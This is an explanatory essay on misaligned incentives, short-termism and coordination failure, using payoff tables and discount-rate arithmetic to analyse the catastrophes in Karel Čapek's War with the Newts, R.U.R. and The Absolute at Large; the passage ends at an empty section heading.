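# Misaligned incentives and short-term decisions as causes of catastrophe, in fiction and in analysis

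## What are misaligned incentives, short-termism and coordination failure?

Firms, governments and other institutions can together bring about an outcome that none of them wants, even when each decision looks reasonable to the person who makes it. Economists, game theorists and philosophers have studied such outcomes under names like the tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma, and novelists have written about them too. The harm ranges from a small nuisance to, in principle, the ruin of a civilisation.

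The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn found a small case of it in his own town, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. In the 1950s a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in every season, but the trains were slow and uncomfortable, and people who could drive, fly or take a bus usually did. The line earned too little to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, to the real dismay of the commuters. Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". On any given day a traveller chose between a train and a car and sensibly took the car. Nobody ever asked the travellers whether they wanted a town with a railway or a town without one. Only the company faced that question, and it had little but ticket sales to go on. (Dismay is cheap, and the story leaves open whether the commuters would have paid what the line cost.)

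### The basic terms

Misaligned incentives are rewards that lead a decision-maker to harm the wider group affected by the decision. An estate agent's commission is an everyday example. *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, describes an American arrangement in which the agent who sells a house keeps about 1.5 percent of the price after paying the firm its half of the fee. If ten more days on the market would raise the price of a $300,000 house by $11,000, the owner would gladly wait. The agent would earn about $165 more for ten extra days of showings and phone calls, and so has good reason to recommend accepting the current offer.

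Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, tested this on some 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own houses. The agents' houses sold for about 3.7 percent more than comparable ones and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer. Agents may look after their houses in ways the records miss, but that doesn't easily explain why the gap was wider where the agent knew much more than the client. The agent need not be short-sighted to prefer a quick sale, and is right to judge that $165 isn't worth ten days' work. Only the owner loses from the quick sale, since the agent saves time and the buyer pays less.

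Short-termism, or myopia, means giving later costs and benefits less weight than the interests of the decision-maker, or of the people they serve, would justify. For example, someone who lives alone might put off the dentist for years, knowing that a filling now would prevent a root canal later. They have no client to mislead, the outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's behaviour, and they both enjoy the delay and suffer its consequences.

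A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could reach together. Basu and Weibull (2002) give an example in *Punctuality*. Two people have an appointment that cannot start until both arrive. Suppose each gains 10 from a prompt start but gives up 6 by being on time, because it means putting down a good novel. If both are on time, each comes out 4 ahead. If both are late, each gets 0. Someone who is on time when the other is late loses 6. So a person who expects the other to be late does best to be late too, and a whole society can settle into lateness although every member would prefer punctuality.

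People in this story can end up late even if they are all perfectly patient, and nobody profits at another's expense. A person does better by being punctual if their partner is punctual, and arriving late doesn't harm a partner who is also late. Basu and Weibull also ask which habit should win in the long run. They cite models in which people mostly do what would have worked best against recent behaviour and occasionally make a random mistake. These models predict lateness nearly all the time whenever the cost of being punctual is more than half the benefit, as it is here, with a cost of 6 and a benefit of 10.

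Many misaligned incentives come from an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so the actor doesn't take it into account. The best-known illustration is the shared pasture in Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the tragedy of the commons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) discusses in detail. Each herdsman takes all the income from an extra cow, while the wear on the grass falls on everyone. If ten herdsmen share the pasture and one more cow earns its owner 100 but does 300 of damage, the owner bears 30 of the damage and gains 70, while the other nine lose 270 between them. An externality can also be a benefit. Every ticket sold in Ithaca helped keep the trains running for the other passengers, but buyers had no reason to count that.

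The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a decision-maker marks down future costs and benefits. At a rate *r*, a loss of *L* that will arrive in *t* years counts today as

*L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

At a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss of 100 in 20 years therefore counts as 100 / 1.03^20, or about 55. At 1 percent it counts as 82, and at 7 percent as 26, so small differences in the rate matter a great deal over long periods. At 3 percent, a loss of 100 a century away counts as about 5.

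Short-termism means discounting the future at a higher rate than the interests at stake justify. Discounting itself is reasonable, because anyone who can earn 3 percent a year can set aside 55 now and have about 100 in twenty years, and so can treat the two amounts as equal. Economists call the rate at which a society is willing to postpone consumption now for more of it later the social rate of discount. Adam Karbowski, writing on how to manage shared resources, argues that every decision about fairness between generations comes down to the choice of that rate.

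A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation or of humanity. Such risks are easy to neglect in ordinary decisions because a chance that is small each year can add up over time. A disaster with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 10 percent chance of happening within a century, but only a 0.4 percent chance during a politician's four-year term. Most of the victims would also be people other than those who took the risk, so the externality is about as large as it can be.

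### Two games

Game theorists use small tables of payoffs to distinguish situations that look alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. In the usual story, two accomplices are arrested and held in separate cells. Each can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect), and a prosecutor has arranged the rewards so that each is always better off confessing. In the tables below, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each entry is the payoff for the player who chooses the row.

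**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players reason this way and end with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing course alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player has to know only his own payoffs to reason this way; he need not distrust the other, or even think about him.

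Real people do not always behave like this. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the Rand Corporation mathematicians usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not defect every time. John Nash replied that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single one. If the players will keep meeting with no fixed end, each can cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. Two players who both do this are in equilibrium if they care enough about later rounds. So patience can matter in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats, but not in one that people play only once.

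In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. The standard version is the stag hunt, based on a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

**Assurance game**

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the same one, but doubt can keep them from reaching it. Hunting stag yields 4 if the partner shows up and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3, so a hunter needs to be more than 75 percent confident in the partner to choose stag. The problem gets worse with more hunters. If ten must all turn up, each needs to be about 97 percent sure of every one of the other nine, assuming they decide independently. Well-meaning and fairly trusting people can easily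 fall short of that.

Even careful writers confuse the two games. The University of Arkansas' *Policies to Address Tardiness Will Not Work, Study Suggests*, a news release that mentions punctuality campaigns in Peru and Ecuador, classifies chronic lateness as a prisoner's dilemma on the grounds that people are late because they expect others to be late. That reasoning describes an assurance game, and Basu and Weibull's payoffs have the same structure as the stag hunt's. The distinction affects which remedy to try. In an assurance game, credible news that the others will cooperate is enough, so a campaign that changed expectations could in principle work. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, such news if anything makes defecting more attractive (in the table above, the gain from defecting stays at 1), so the payoffs themselves have to change. One option is a rule that limits all competitors at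 once, with a penalty for breaking it.

The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction in Sen (1967), *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, while arguing about how much a society ought to save. He called the many-person prisoner's dilemma the "isolation paradox" and contrasted it with the "assurance problem"; Hammond (2008), *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, lays out both games formally. The paradox applies to saving roughly as follows. Suppose I care somewhat about future generations and would save more for them if everyone else had to do the same, but saving more on my own would cost me more than the good it did is worth to me. If everyone is in my position, everyone saves little. An observer who saw only the low saving would conclude that people cared little for the future, when it was partly a result of the situation each of them was in.

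Economists took this as a reason for governments to use a discount rate below the market's. Warr and Wright (1981) dispute this in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*. In their three-period model, which has the same pattern of concern for later generations, the right rate was the market rate whether or not the isolation paradox held. Their result concerns one policy conclusion in one model, and it does not resolve the more basic difficulty that we often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether people are short-sighted or stuck in a coordination failure.

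### Čapek's novel and a reading of it

Karel Čapek (1890–1938) was a Czech novelist, playwright and journalist, known abroad mainly for *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". He published *War with the Newts* in 1936, when Hitler was in power and Čapek was an outspoken anti-fascist. In this satire, told largely through invented newspaper cuttings, board minutes and scholarly papers, people breed, sell and arm intelligent giant salamanders until the salamanders start to sink the continents.

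Lizka Vaintrob, now a researcher at the research group Forethought, wrote about the novel for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The Forum's *Effective altruism art and fiction* page lists her essay under 22 December 2021. Most of it is a warm recommendation, much of it about how the characters talk themselves out of believing that the newts have feelings. But she also says the whole book is about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or loses its future for good. In her summary, short-sighted incentives drive people to make dangerous moves that threaten the fate of humanity. She thinks Čapek, despite the fantasy, got "the role of misaligned incentives" extremely right. As evidence she quotes a passage near the end, in which a fifth of Europe is under water and every factory, bank and country is still supplying the newts.

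She does not expect the novel to overturn anyone's thinking about the long-term future, and she dislikes judging science fiction by its predictions. She uses "myopic" and "misaligned" about a line apart, as if they described one fault, but the examples of the estate agent and the dental patient show that they are two. The passage she quotes fits either. A factory owner might go on selling to the newts because he cannot see past this year's accounts, or because he knows that the other factories will sell if he stops.

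### Short sight or structure?

Short-termism and coordination failure can each lead to overgrazing without the other. Suppose an extra cow on the pasture still earns 100 now, but its 300 of damage arrives in twenty years. Even if the ten herdsmen are perfectly patient, with a discount rate of zero, each weighs only his own 30 of the damage against 100 of income and adds the cow. A single owner would bear all the damage. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it counts as 166 today, more than the 100 of income, so he leaves the cow out. At 7 percent it counts as 78, so he adds the cow. If his real interests justify 3 percent and he acts on 7, short-termism has caused the damage even though he shares the pasture with no one.

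Either cause can be enough on its own, and they call for different remedies. Tying a manager's pay to results many years off, for example, may reduce short-termism. It does nothing for the ten herdsmen, who need a common rule or a single owner. But a common rule is not much use if the people who write it discount the future as steeply as the impatient owner does.

The division is not clean. The philosopher Warren Quinn, building on an example of Derek Parfit's, imagined a person attached to a device that passes an electric current through the body. Every day for ten years, the person may turn it up one setting and collect a thousand dollars. No one can feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money seems right each time. By the end the person has over three and a half million dollars and would give it all up to return to the first setting. The person has no rivals,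 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that caring about one's life as a whole does not by itself defeat the daily argument for one more turn. Even a patient person acting alone can be trapped by a series of small choices, much as the travellers of Ithaca were. So when the governments and companies in Čapek's novel sell the newts one more shipment, it is worth asking both what each of them could have seen and what any of them could have changed by stopping.

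## What does Čapek blame for the catastrophe?

On 27 September 1935, the day he finished the last chapter of *War with the Newts*, Čapek wrote that he expected humanity to perish from "mere reasons of state, economics, prestige, and so on", without any cosmic accident. He said nationalism was the chapter's main character and called it "a loathsome chapter based solely on logic". He was writing for an anthology edited by the Russian writer Maxim Gorky, in which people around the world described how they had spent that day. It was published in Moscow in 1937, and the Czech novelist Ivan Klíma quotes Čapek's entry in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*.

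A foreign minister or a company chairman could publicly defend any motive on that list, which includes neither malice nor short-sightedness. The remark about logic suggests that Čapek thought the catastrophe followed from the way states and firms ordinarily reason.

A few lines about one chapter can't settle what the whole novel blames, but Čapek also left a comment on how the book began. It seems to date from 1936, because he says the idea came to him "last spring" and he had finished writing by the autumn of 1935. The world looked bleak economically and worse politically, and he had happened to write that evolution might have taken another path than ours. He began to wonder whether another civilised species would fight the same wars, and what people would say if an animal claimed that its education and numbers entitled it to the whole world. On this account, the newts began as a way of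 looking at human history, including the politics of the time.

Critics who disagree about the cause still focus on the same few characters. Captain van Toch finds the newts off an island in the Dutch East Indies. The industrialist G. H. Bondy puts up the money and later builds a syndicate that sells the newts as labourers. Bondy's doorman, Mr Povondra, lets the captain in to see him.

### Short sight and injustice

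The literary scholar John Rieder argues in *On Karel Čapek's Prophetic Science Fiction Novel 'War With the Newts'* that Čapek was telling his contemporaries that their shortsighted and unjust way of living was suicidal. The best evidence for this shortsightedness is a mock historian in the middle of the novel, who boasts that people now measure events by "the three-month periods for which the quarterly economic statistics were published". He adds that migrations of peoples used to take centuries, but modern transport could finish one in three years, since otherwise there would be no profit in it.

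The pearl business also fits Rieder's reading. The newts gather pearls so well that within a few years they empty the Pacific fishery and glut the market. In Rieder's account, one company did most of this damage to its own business, much like an impatient sole owner who overgrazes a pasture, and then switched to selling the newts' labour.

The reading fits less well with the passage Vaintrob quotes, where suppliers keep delivering after a fifth of Europe has gone under water. A high discount rate could lead them to ignore a loss twenty years away, but this loss has already happened. At most, they could still be short-sighted about the other four fifths.

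Rieder's charge also includes injustice. The newts speak, read and produce professors of mathematics, but the people who buy them treat them as a natural resource. One of Čapek's invented newspaper reports estimates that only 25 to 30 percent of the newts captured for the illegal trade survive the voyage. This is a severe externality, since the harm falls on the newts and nobody consults them.

The link between the cruelty and the flood is less obvious. History Today's *Karel Čapek's Rise of the Newts* suggests that people who despised the newts underestimated them, and so the attack took them by surprise. Revenge is a weaker link, because the newts' leader, the Chief Salamander, wants land for a population that has outgrown the shallow water it lives in. The newts have already blown up much of Louisiana by the time he says so, but he then demands to buy more coasts and threatens force if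 people refuse. If people had treated the newts kindly but bred them just as fast, the newts would still have needed the coasts.

### Decent people who do not object

Gregory Morrison (2017), in *Before the Flood*, blames people who mean no harm. He dwells on Bellamy, a newt trader who is told during a chess game that his work is a shabby kind of slave trade. Bellamy replies that "Newts are Newts" and calls check. His opponent loses the game and concludes that Bellamy is incorrigible because he never has anything evil in mind.

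Morrison's domestic example is the doorman Povondra. He takes his son to a sideshow where a sick newt does sums, and the sight sickens him, but he feels no duty to do anything. For years he collects cuttings about the newts without noticing where events are heading. Morrison connects him with Čapek's remark that fascism rose through "the mass failure of individuals".

Critics disagree about Povondra, the doorman who let the captain in. History Today gives him the largest share of the blame, arguing that he alone acts against his better judgement and that the newts would have stayed on their island if he had sent the captain away. Klíma calls him the one person in the book who meets his responsibility. Klíma's view is easier to defend. Povondra admitted a fat, perspiring stranger who turned out to be his employer's childhood friend, and he could not have guessed what would follow. The captain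 lacked only the money for a boat, and he could probably have attracted another investor with the prospect of cheap pearls.

Some people in the novel object to the newt trade. Bellamy's opponent criticizes it to his face, and an international League for the Protection of Salamanders gets tall fences built around the newts' camps, officially to protect them from molestation but mainly, according to a passage in Rieder, to keep them away from humans. These objections don't affect sales. Only a ban could stop the trade, and a ban needs a great many people to demand it. Each person who keeps quiet, as the doorman Povondra does, makes a ban a little less likely, but one doorman speaking up would change almost nothing. His silence is therefore as hard to interpret as the low saving in Sen's isolation paradox. It could come from indifference or from a fair estimate of how little one person can do.

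### Whom do the newts stand for?

Some critics of the 1930s took the book for an anti-fascist pamphlet, and Klíma, writing half a century after Čapek's death, found official Czech and Soviet literary history still supporting that view. Much in the text encourages it. The Chief Salamander turns out to be a human named Andreas Schultze, who served in the World War and recalls Hitler. He demands more room for his people, and a cult forms around the supposedly superior Nordic newt.

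History Today reads the newts as a stand-in for nationalist parties and the humans' concessions as mockery of appeasement. It connects them with Czechoslovakia's alliances, under which the Soviet Union would help only if France did first. This arrangement resembles the stag hunt. TheArticle's *How the human race succumbed* also counts appeasement among Čapek's targets, citing the European powers' offer to give the newts a free hand in China if they leave Europe alone. Čapek finished the book three years before the Munich agreement, so he can only have been mocking earlier concessions or appeasement in general.

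Morrison rejects the equation of newts with Nazis. He argues that it turns the Nazis into savages from outside civilisation, while the newts are victims of a civilisation that cares only about efficiency and low cost. Rieder points out that for two thirds of the novel the war consists of humans attacking newts, and he can't understand how critics overlooked the newts' likeness to colonised peoples for so long. He also reads the newts' growing numbers as a joke about Marx, in which the workers finally overwhelm the system that multiplied them.

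Elizabeth Maslen, in *Proper Words in Proper Places*, is probably right that no single interpretation explains the newts. They evoke slavery and colonial exploitation in some places and the manipulation of the lower classes in others, and she thinks Čapek uses them mainly as a measure of human failings. In one scene, a newt in the Galápagos who has learned Czech from a manual asks two Czech tourists whether their nation groaned during its three hundred years of servitude. He is delighted to hear that it did, but the tourists miss the resemblance to his own position.

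Anna Gawarecka observes in *The War with the Newts* that interpretations of Čapek's novel have followed the politics and scholarly fashions of their day, from anti-totalitarian through Marxist to postmodern readings. In a recent example, Lossi 36's *The Newts are already here* (2026) compares the newts to AI systems, which also learn from human material and follow the logic people taught them. The essay blames shortsightedness in the face of excitement, but notes that each step in the novel seems rational when people take it.

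The dispute over what the newts represent makes little difference to the question of cause. Whether they are slaves, workers or machines, the same companies sell them explosives for the same reasons. Only reading them strictly as fascists changes much, because the enemy's aggression then causes most of the damage and humans are at fault only for giving way. The last chapter counts against that reading, because Čapek imagines there that the victorious newts will split into rival factions and fight until none are left. By then they have no human enemy, and the nationalism he named in his diary entry destroys them.

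### R.U.R. and the directors' defence

In Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921), the directors of a company argue about what caused the end of the world while it is happening. The company, Rossum's Universal Robots, makes artificial people from synthetic living matter at a single factory on an island. In the opening scene the commercial director, Busman, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that a robot costs 120 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and three quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Factories are buying robots as fast as they can, he says, "and those that aren't are going bankrupt" (David Wyllie's translation).

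A manufacturer who dislikes robots can therefore avoid using them only by closing down. The workers lose their jobs. Harry Domin, the director general, admits this and expects some terrible things to happen along the way, but he promises that within ten years robots will make so much that everything will be free.

Ten years later Helena, now married to Domin, recounts what has happened since. Workers rose up and smashed robots, the robots received weapons to defend themselves and killed many people, and governments then used them as soldiers in war after war. A week-old newspaper reports that robot troops have massacred more than 700,000 people on a commander's orders. Domin calls all this a transitional stage. Women have also stopped having children, which Dr Gall, the head of research, attributes to the robots having made mankind superfluous. When Helena asks him whether anyone is urging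 the company to stop, he answers that it would be suicide. People would lynch anyone who did, since they would have to go back to working for a living.

Then robots in Le Havre form a union and call on the robots of the world. When a mail boat arrives on time, the directors believe the revolt has failed, and Helena begs them to close the factory. Domin wants to increase production instead, "precisely because there's been a revolt". He plans a factory in every country to make "national robots", with a different colour and language in each, so that they can't understand one another and organise. People will also train them to hate the robots from every other factory. Domin means to protect mankind by building into the robots the same divisions that had led governments to buy them as soldiers. He asks for another hundred years for humanity to become what it could be, so he is planning for the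 long term, however flawed his judgement. The boat is in fact carrying leaflets that call on robots to exterminate mankind.

With the house surrounded, the directors look for someone to blame. Alquist, the head of construction, accuses the shareholders, whose "only dream was their dividend". Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) reads the play as partly a story of how the profit motive ends humanity. It quotes the speech from an English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, where dividends "are the ruin of mankind", but warns that the English editions took liberties with the text. Alquist soon also blames science, technology and everyone in the room, including himself. Domin replies that he wouldn't have spent an hour on the dividends and wanted to free people from drudgery. Klíma thinks that ideal is what proves fatal, because people like Domin ruin the world by trying to remake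 it.

Gall then confesses that he secretly altered some robots to make them more like people, as Helena had begged him to do out of pity. Busman replies that Gall changed only a few hundred robots, about one in a million, so the change hardly matters. He blames the company for making too many robots, and says that supply and demand, never the directors, controlled output: "Every miserable, greedy, dirty new order added its own pebble to the avalanche." His figures imply several hundred million robots. At the 15,000 a day of the opening scene, ten years would have produced only about 55 million, so orders must have grown greatly.

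Busman's speech explains the customers' behaviour well but the company's badly. The few hundred robots Gall altered matter more than their share suggests, since Damon, the best of them, went to a firm in Le Havre, where the first union appeared, and another, Radius, leads the attack. Busman's appeal to supply and demand is weak too. The company has the only factory and keeps the formula in its safe, so it could sell fewer robots without losing the orders to a rival. The mob that Gall feared was a real constraint on the company, but a different one from the threat of bankruptcy facing the manufacturers that bought its robots.

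Helena shows how much freedom the company had to act differently. On the morning of the attack she burns both copies of the formula, and nobody left alive can make another robot without it. Before the directors learn of this, they vote to trade the formula for safe passage for the thirty or so people on the island, although Domin has told them that they are selling the fate of mankind. No competitor forces them into the trade, which would save their own lives and leave everyone else to live with the consequences.

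### A by-product without a price

Čapek's *The Absolute at Large* (1922) begins with Bondy, an industrialist who thinks business is bad. He runs a company with ten factories and 34,000 employees, and Čapek later reused him in the newt novel. On New Year's Day 1943, Bondy notices a small advertisement for an invention, "suitable for any factory, for immediate sale, personal reasons". The inventor is an old schoolmate, Marek, whose atomic engine can drive machinery for months on one bucket of coal. According to Standard Ebooks' summary, the engine also gives off pure divinity as a waste product. Marek explains this drawback to Bondy, who markets the engines anyway.

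Factory owners pay for the engine and the coal, but nobody pays for the divinity the engine releases. It makes believers of the people nearby, whether or not they own an engine. This is an externality, though an odd one because faith sounds like a benefit. Klíma describes how each believer thinks he has found the true god and sets out to save the others, until the quarrels grow into wars. History Today adds an economic crisis and nationalist takeovers. A more far-sighted factory owner wouldn't have prevented this, because he too would have had no reason to consider how his engine affected the neighbours.

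Čapek offers a moral cure in this novel. Near the end, one character concludes that the world will be bad until people believe in people. *Centenary of a serial* (2022), a Charles University paper, likewise finds that in the book humans cause mankind's downfall and only they can save it.

### What stays the same and what changes

In all three works a company sells something its customers have good reason to want, and much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the sale. The sellers' foresight and motives vary. Domin plans a century ahead out of idealism, while Marek is getting rid of a problem. Bondy in the newt novel, as Morrison describes him, is "interested in business as an artist" and dreams of new continents, while the mock historian in the same book counts in quarters. Disaster follows in each case, so Čapek evidently didn't think short-sightedness was necessary for catastrophe,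 though he thought it common and ridiculous.

An author can make any outcome follow from any cause, so the pattern is evidence only of what Čapek blamed. Klíma would describe the common factor differently, as a lack of people who feel personally responsible for what they start. The two descriptions are compatible, because a seller who felt responsible for what happened to strangers would take external costs into account.

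The supply of robots is also easier to stop than the supply of newts. One person ends the manufacture of robots by burning the formula. The newts need no formula because they breed on their own, and every country keeps them. If one supplier stops selling them explosives, a competitor takes the order.

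## Can the trade in armed newts be written as a game?

If a competitor will take the order, every supplier has a reason to keep selling arms to the newts, even a supplier who fears them. The strength of that reason depends on a few quantities. By assigning numbers to these quantities, we can work out when a group of sensible governments would arm the newts.

### Ten states and a flood

Suppose ten coastal states each decide, once and without knowing what the others will do, whether to arm their newts. Arming is worth £2 billion to the state that does it, but adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a flood that would cost every state £100 billion. Each state that arms therefore costs each of the ten, itself included, an expected £1 billion (1% of £100 billion).

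If *m* of the other nine arm, a state that stays out can expect −*m*. A state that joins them gains 2 but adds its own point of risk, so it can expect 2 − (*m* + 1), or 1 − *m*. The extreme cases look like this:

| | No other state arms | All nine others arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0 | −9 |
| **Arm** | +1 | −8 |

Arming comes out 1 ahead in both columns and in every case between them, because a state's own choice always brings it 2 and costs it 1. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. So all ten arm, and each expects −8 when each could have had 0. The governments may know every figure in the table, and they need not be short-sighted, since I have counted the flood at its full cost with no discount for its lying in the future. (If the ten risks are independent, the chance of a flood is about 9.6 percent instead of 10, which changes nothing important.)

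More generally, let *b* be the gain from arming, *h* the expected harm that one state's arming does to each state, and *n* the number of states. A state does better by arming if *b* is greater than *h*. All of them do worse when all arm if *b* is less than *nh*. The trap therefore exists when

*h* < *b* < *nh*,

that is, when the private gain lies between the harm to oneself and the harm to all. Here 1 < 2 < 10. If arming were worth only 0.5, no state would bother. If it were worth 12, all ten would arm and come out 2 ahead, even allowing for the flood. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on why long working hours persist, proves that two conditions of this kind leave universal defection as the only equilibrium, and that among identical players no other conditions will do it.

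A treaty among only some of the states benefits the outsiders more than the signatories. Suppose three states agree not to arm, and keep the agreement. Each gives up its gain of 2 and avoids 3 of expected harm, so it moves from −8 to −7. The seven outsiders also avoid 3 of expected harm but give up nothing, so each moves from −8 to −5. The three are better off than with no treaty, but each would do better still if three other states signed instead.

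### What the numbers stand for in the novel

In Čapek's novel, the newts are valuable for their labour, their purchases and their military use. They build islands and harbours. By the middle of the book, their orders account for a fifth of world output in heavy industry and precision engineering, and coal production has risen by 18.6 percent. France arms its newts to guard the coast. After they torpedo a French cruiser, apparently mistaking its coloured rockets for a signal to attack, the minister for the navy tells parliament that France cannot simply stop. He says French newts have only light cannon, while the German ones have 32-centimetre mortars. France has an underwater arsenal every 24 kilometres, compared with every 20 for Italy and every 18 for Germany.

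The harm often falls far from the state that armed the newts. On the Coconut Isles, newts use an underwater explosive called W3 against the crew of a ship that has come to catch them, and nearly everyone aboard dies. An inquiry concludes that the W3 came from the fortification works at Singapore, where newts used it to clear rock, but cannot discover how it reached the islands. The authorities keep supplying it because nothing else is as effective and "relatively safe".

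Under the London Convention, the governments promise to give newts nothing heavier than the guns used against sharks. They break this promise in secret, and checking underwater is nearly impossible. So many divers drown while trying to see what the newts are doing that nobody believes the deaths are accidents. It is therefore fair to assume in the game that each state chooses without knowing what the others are doing.

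### The pasture and the security dilemma

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes the same game, played with cattle on a shared pasture. In the earlier example of ten herdsmen, the owner's gain of 100 was more than his own share of the damage, 30, but less than the total damage of 300. Hardin also described how overgrazing develops over time. An open pasture may work well for centuries because war, poaching and disease keep down the numbers of people and cattle, but overgrazing begins when society becomes stable and those checks disappear. His remedy was coercion that the people affected agree to, though the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found communities that managed their commons without outside control.

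This account fits the second of the novel's three parts, in which the newts spread around the world. Sharks had kept them to a few bays. Once the newts have underwater pistols, losses to sharks fall almost to zero, and the population grows to seven billion on more than 60 percent of the world's coastline. Each owner benefits from the work of his own newts, but everyone is affected by the crowding on the coasts. Čapek tries out the usual legal remedy for an externality, which is to hold the owner responsible. A port authority's newts overrun a farmer's private beach in Durban and build a dock there. The court orders the authority to remove the newts and their dock, and forbids it to use newts for the demolition without the farmer's consent. The authority objects without success that nobody can fence newts in at sea, which is why the ruling can't work.

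A neighbour's cannon may make a state want one for its own safety, whereas a neighbour's extra cow does not make a herdsman need another for his. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), an article on international politics, uses "security dilemma" for cases in which the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but a navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid its neighbours' coasts, whatever the admirals intend.

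A small change turns the ten-state game into a security dilemma. Suppose the labour of armed newts is worth only 0.3 to a state, but being armed is worth another 0.2 for each rival that has armed, because an unarmed state is open to threats. The expected harm of arming is still 1. Arming brings a state 0.3 if no rival has armed and 0.9 if three have, so in both cases it stays unarmed. If four have armed, arming brings 1.1, and the state arms. If all nine have, it brings 2.1, about what it did in the first game. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, one in which nobody arms and one in which everybody does. If each state fears that four rivals will arm, all ten will arm.

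Jervis writes down both versions, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the security dilemma comes mainly from the fear of being exploited, rather than from the hope of exploiting others.

This better describes the last part of the novel, up to the newts' first attacks. Britain and France each build a fortress under the English Channel, probably beginning at the same time, because each fears the other will get there first. Their newts clash, and the two countries come close to war. They step back when a British minister realises that Britain has officially banned newts from its home waters and so cannot complain of an attack on them. The two navies then agree on a neutral zone five kilometres wide, as two states can when they share a fear and have a visible boundary.

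Čapek also reverses the geography of the dilemma. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars with Austria. The sea gave Britain time to see whether a disturbance on the Continent was dangerous, while Austria had strong neighbours and felt it had to interfere early. In the novel the danger comes from the sea. A French commentator, whom Čapek names the Marquis de Sade, remarks that for once nobody need envy the English their isolation, and claims that German newts have been drilling into the chalk near Dover.

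Governments can also make the dilemma look worse than it is by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the Persian border. It considers what follows if Britain builds alone, if Russia builds alone and if both build. If both build, both will have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, which the memorandum treats as better than letting Russia build alone. It leaves out the possibility that neither builds. The French minister's speech about arsenals leaves out the same option.

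### What kind of game was Vaduz?

After the newts begin to blow up coastlines, Britain forbids all supplies to them. It is then a state that abstains almost alone, and does worse than −9. The newts blockade it, and within six weeks it has lost four fifths of its shipping, warships included. The other European powers, worried about the balance of power, stop it from building the aircraft it needs to bring in food, and sell it bread at ten shillings a loaf. The nations then meet at Vaduz, in the Alps, where no newt can reach them. (Čapek had followed the real thing: his *Little Weekly Report* (1932), a newspaper piece, was on the Disarmament Conference.)

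Britain proposes that every state should at least stop supplying the newts with weapons and explosives. The conference rejects this on the grounds that the London Convention already forbids such supplies, that nobody can prevent a state from equipping its own newts to defend its shores, and that seafaring nations naturally want good relations with the residents of the sea. Each state does promise to send arms to any state that the newts attack.

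One way to classify the game is to ask what a delegate would do if he knew that all the others would keep the embargo. In an assurance game, he would keep it too. At Vaduz, breaking it would have made his country the newts' only supplier, with orders that had recently kept a fifth of heavy industry busy, payment in gold, and the goodwill of an enemy that had just starved Britain. I think this would have tempted most of the delegates, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

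But the same governments also had a reason that belongs to the assurance game. Some time before the conference, an anonymous pamphlet signed X had called on the world to stop arming the newts. People objected that no state would disarm without being sure that the others were not arming in secret. Someone who wanted to disarm might say this. They also objected that a state that drove its newts away would only hand their labour and fighting strength to its rivals. This second objection would hold however many other states had already driven theirs away.

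The delegates need not all have been in the same position, and a few willing sellers may have been enough. Dasdan gives an example with two unequal players, which I have relabelled here for a cautious state and a seller:

| | Seller keeps embargo | Seller breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious state keeps embargo** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Cautious state breaks it** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The cautious state would keep the embargo if the seller did, since it would get 3 rather than 2. But the seller does better by breaking the embargo whatever the cautious state does. The cautious state can see this, so it breaks the embargo too, and each gets 1. In the ten-state version with fear included, four states that always arm would lead the other six to arm as well. Credible promises from the cautious majority would not have helped at Vaduz unless somebody could also change what the sellers stood to gain.

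Inspection might have helped among the cautious states. Jervis argues that it eases the dilemma when each side will cooperate if the other does, because it gives warning of cheating. He also recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that a cheated state loses little. The drowned divers rule out inspection, and by the time of the conference the newts are not offering small steps.

### Payoffs that move

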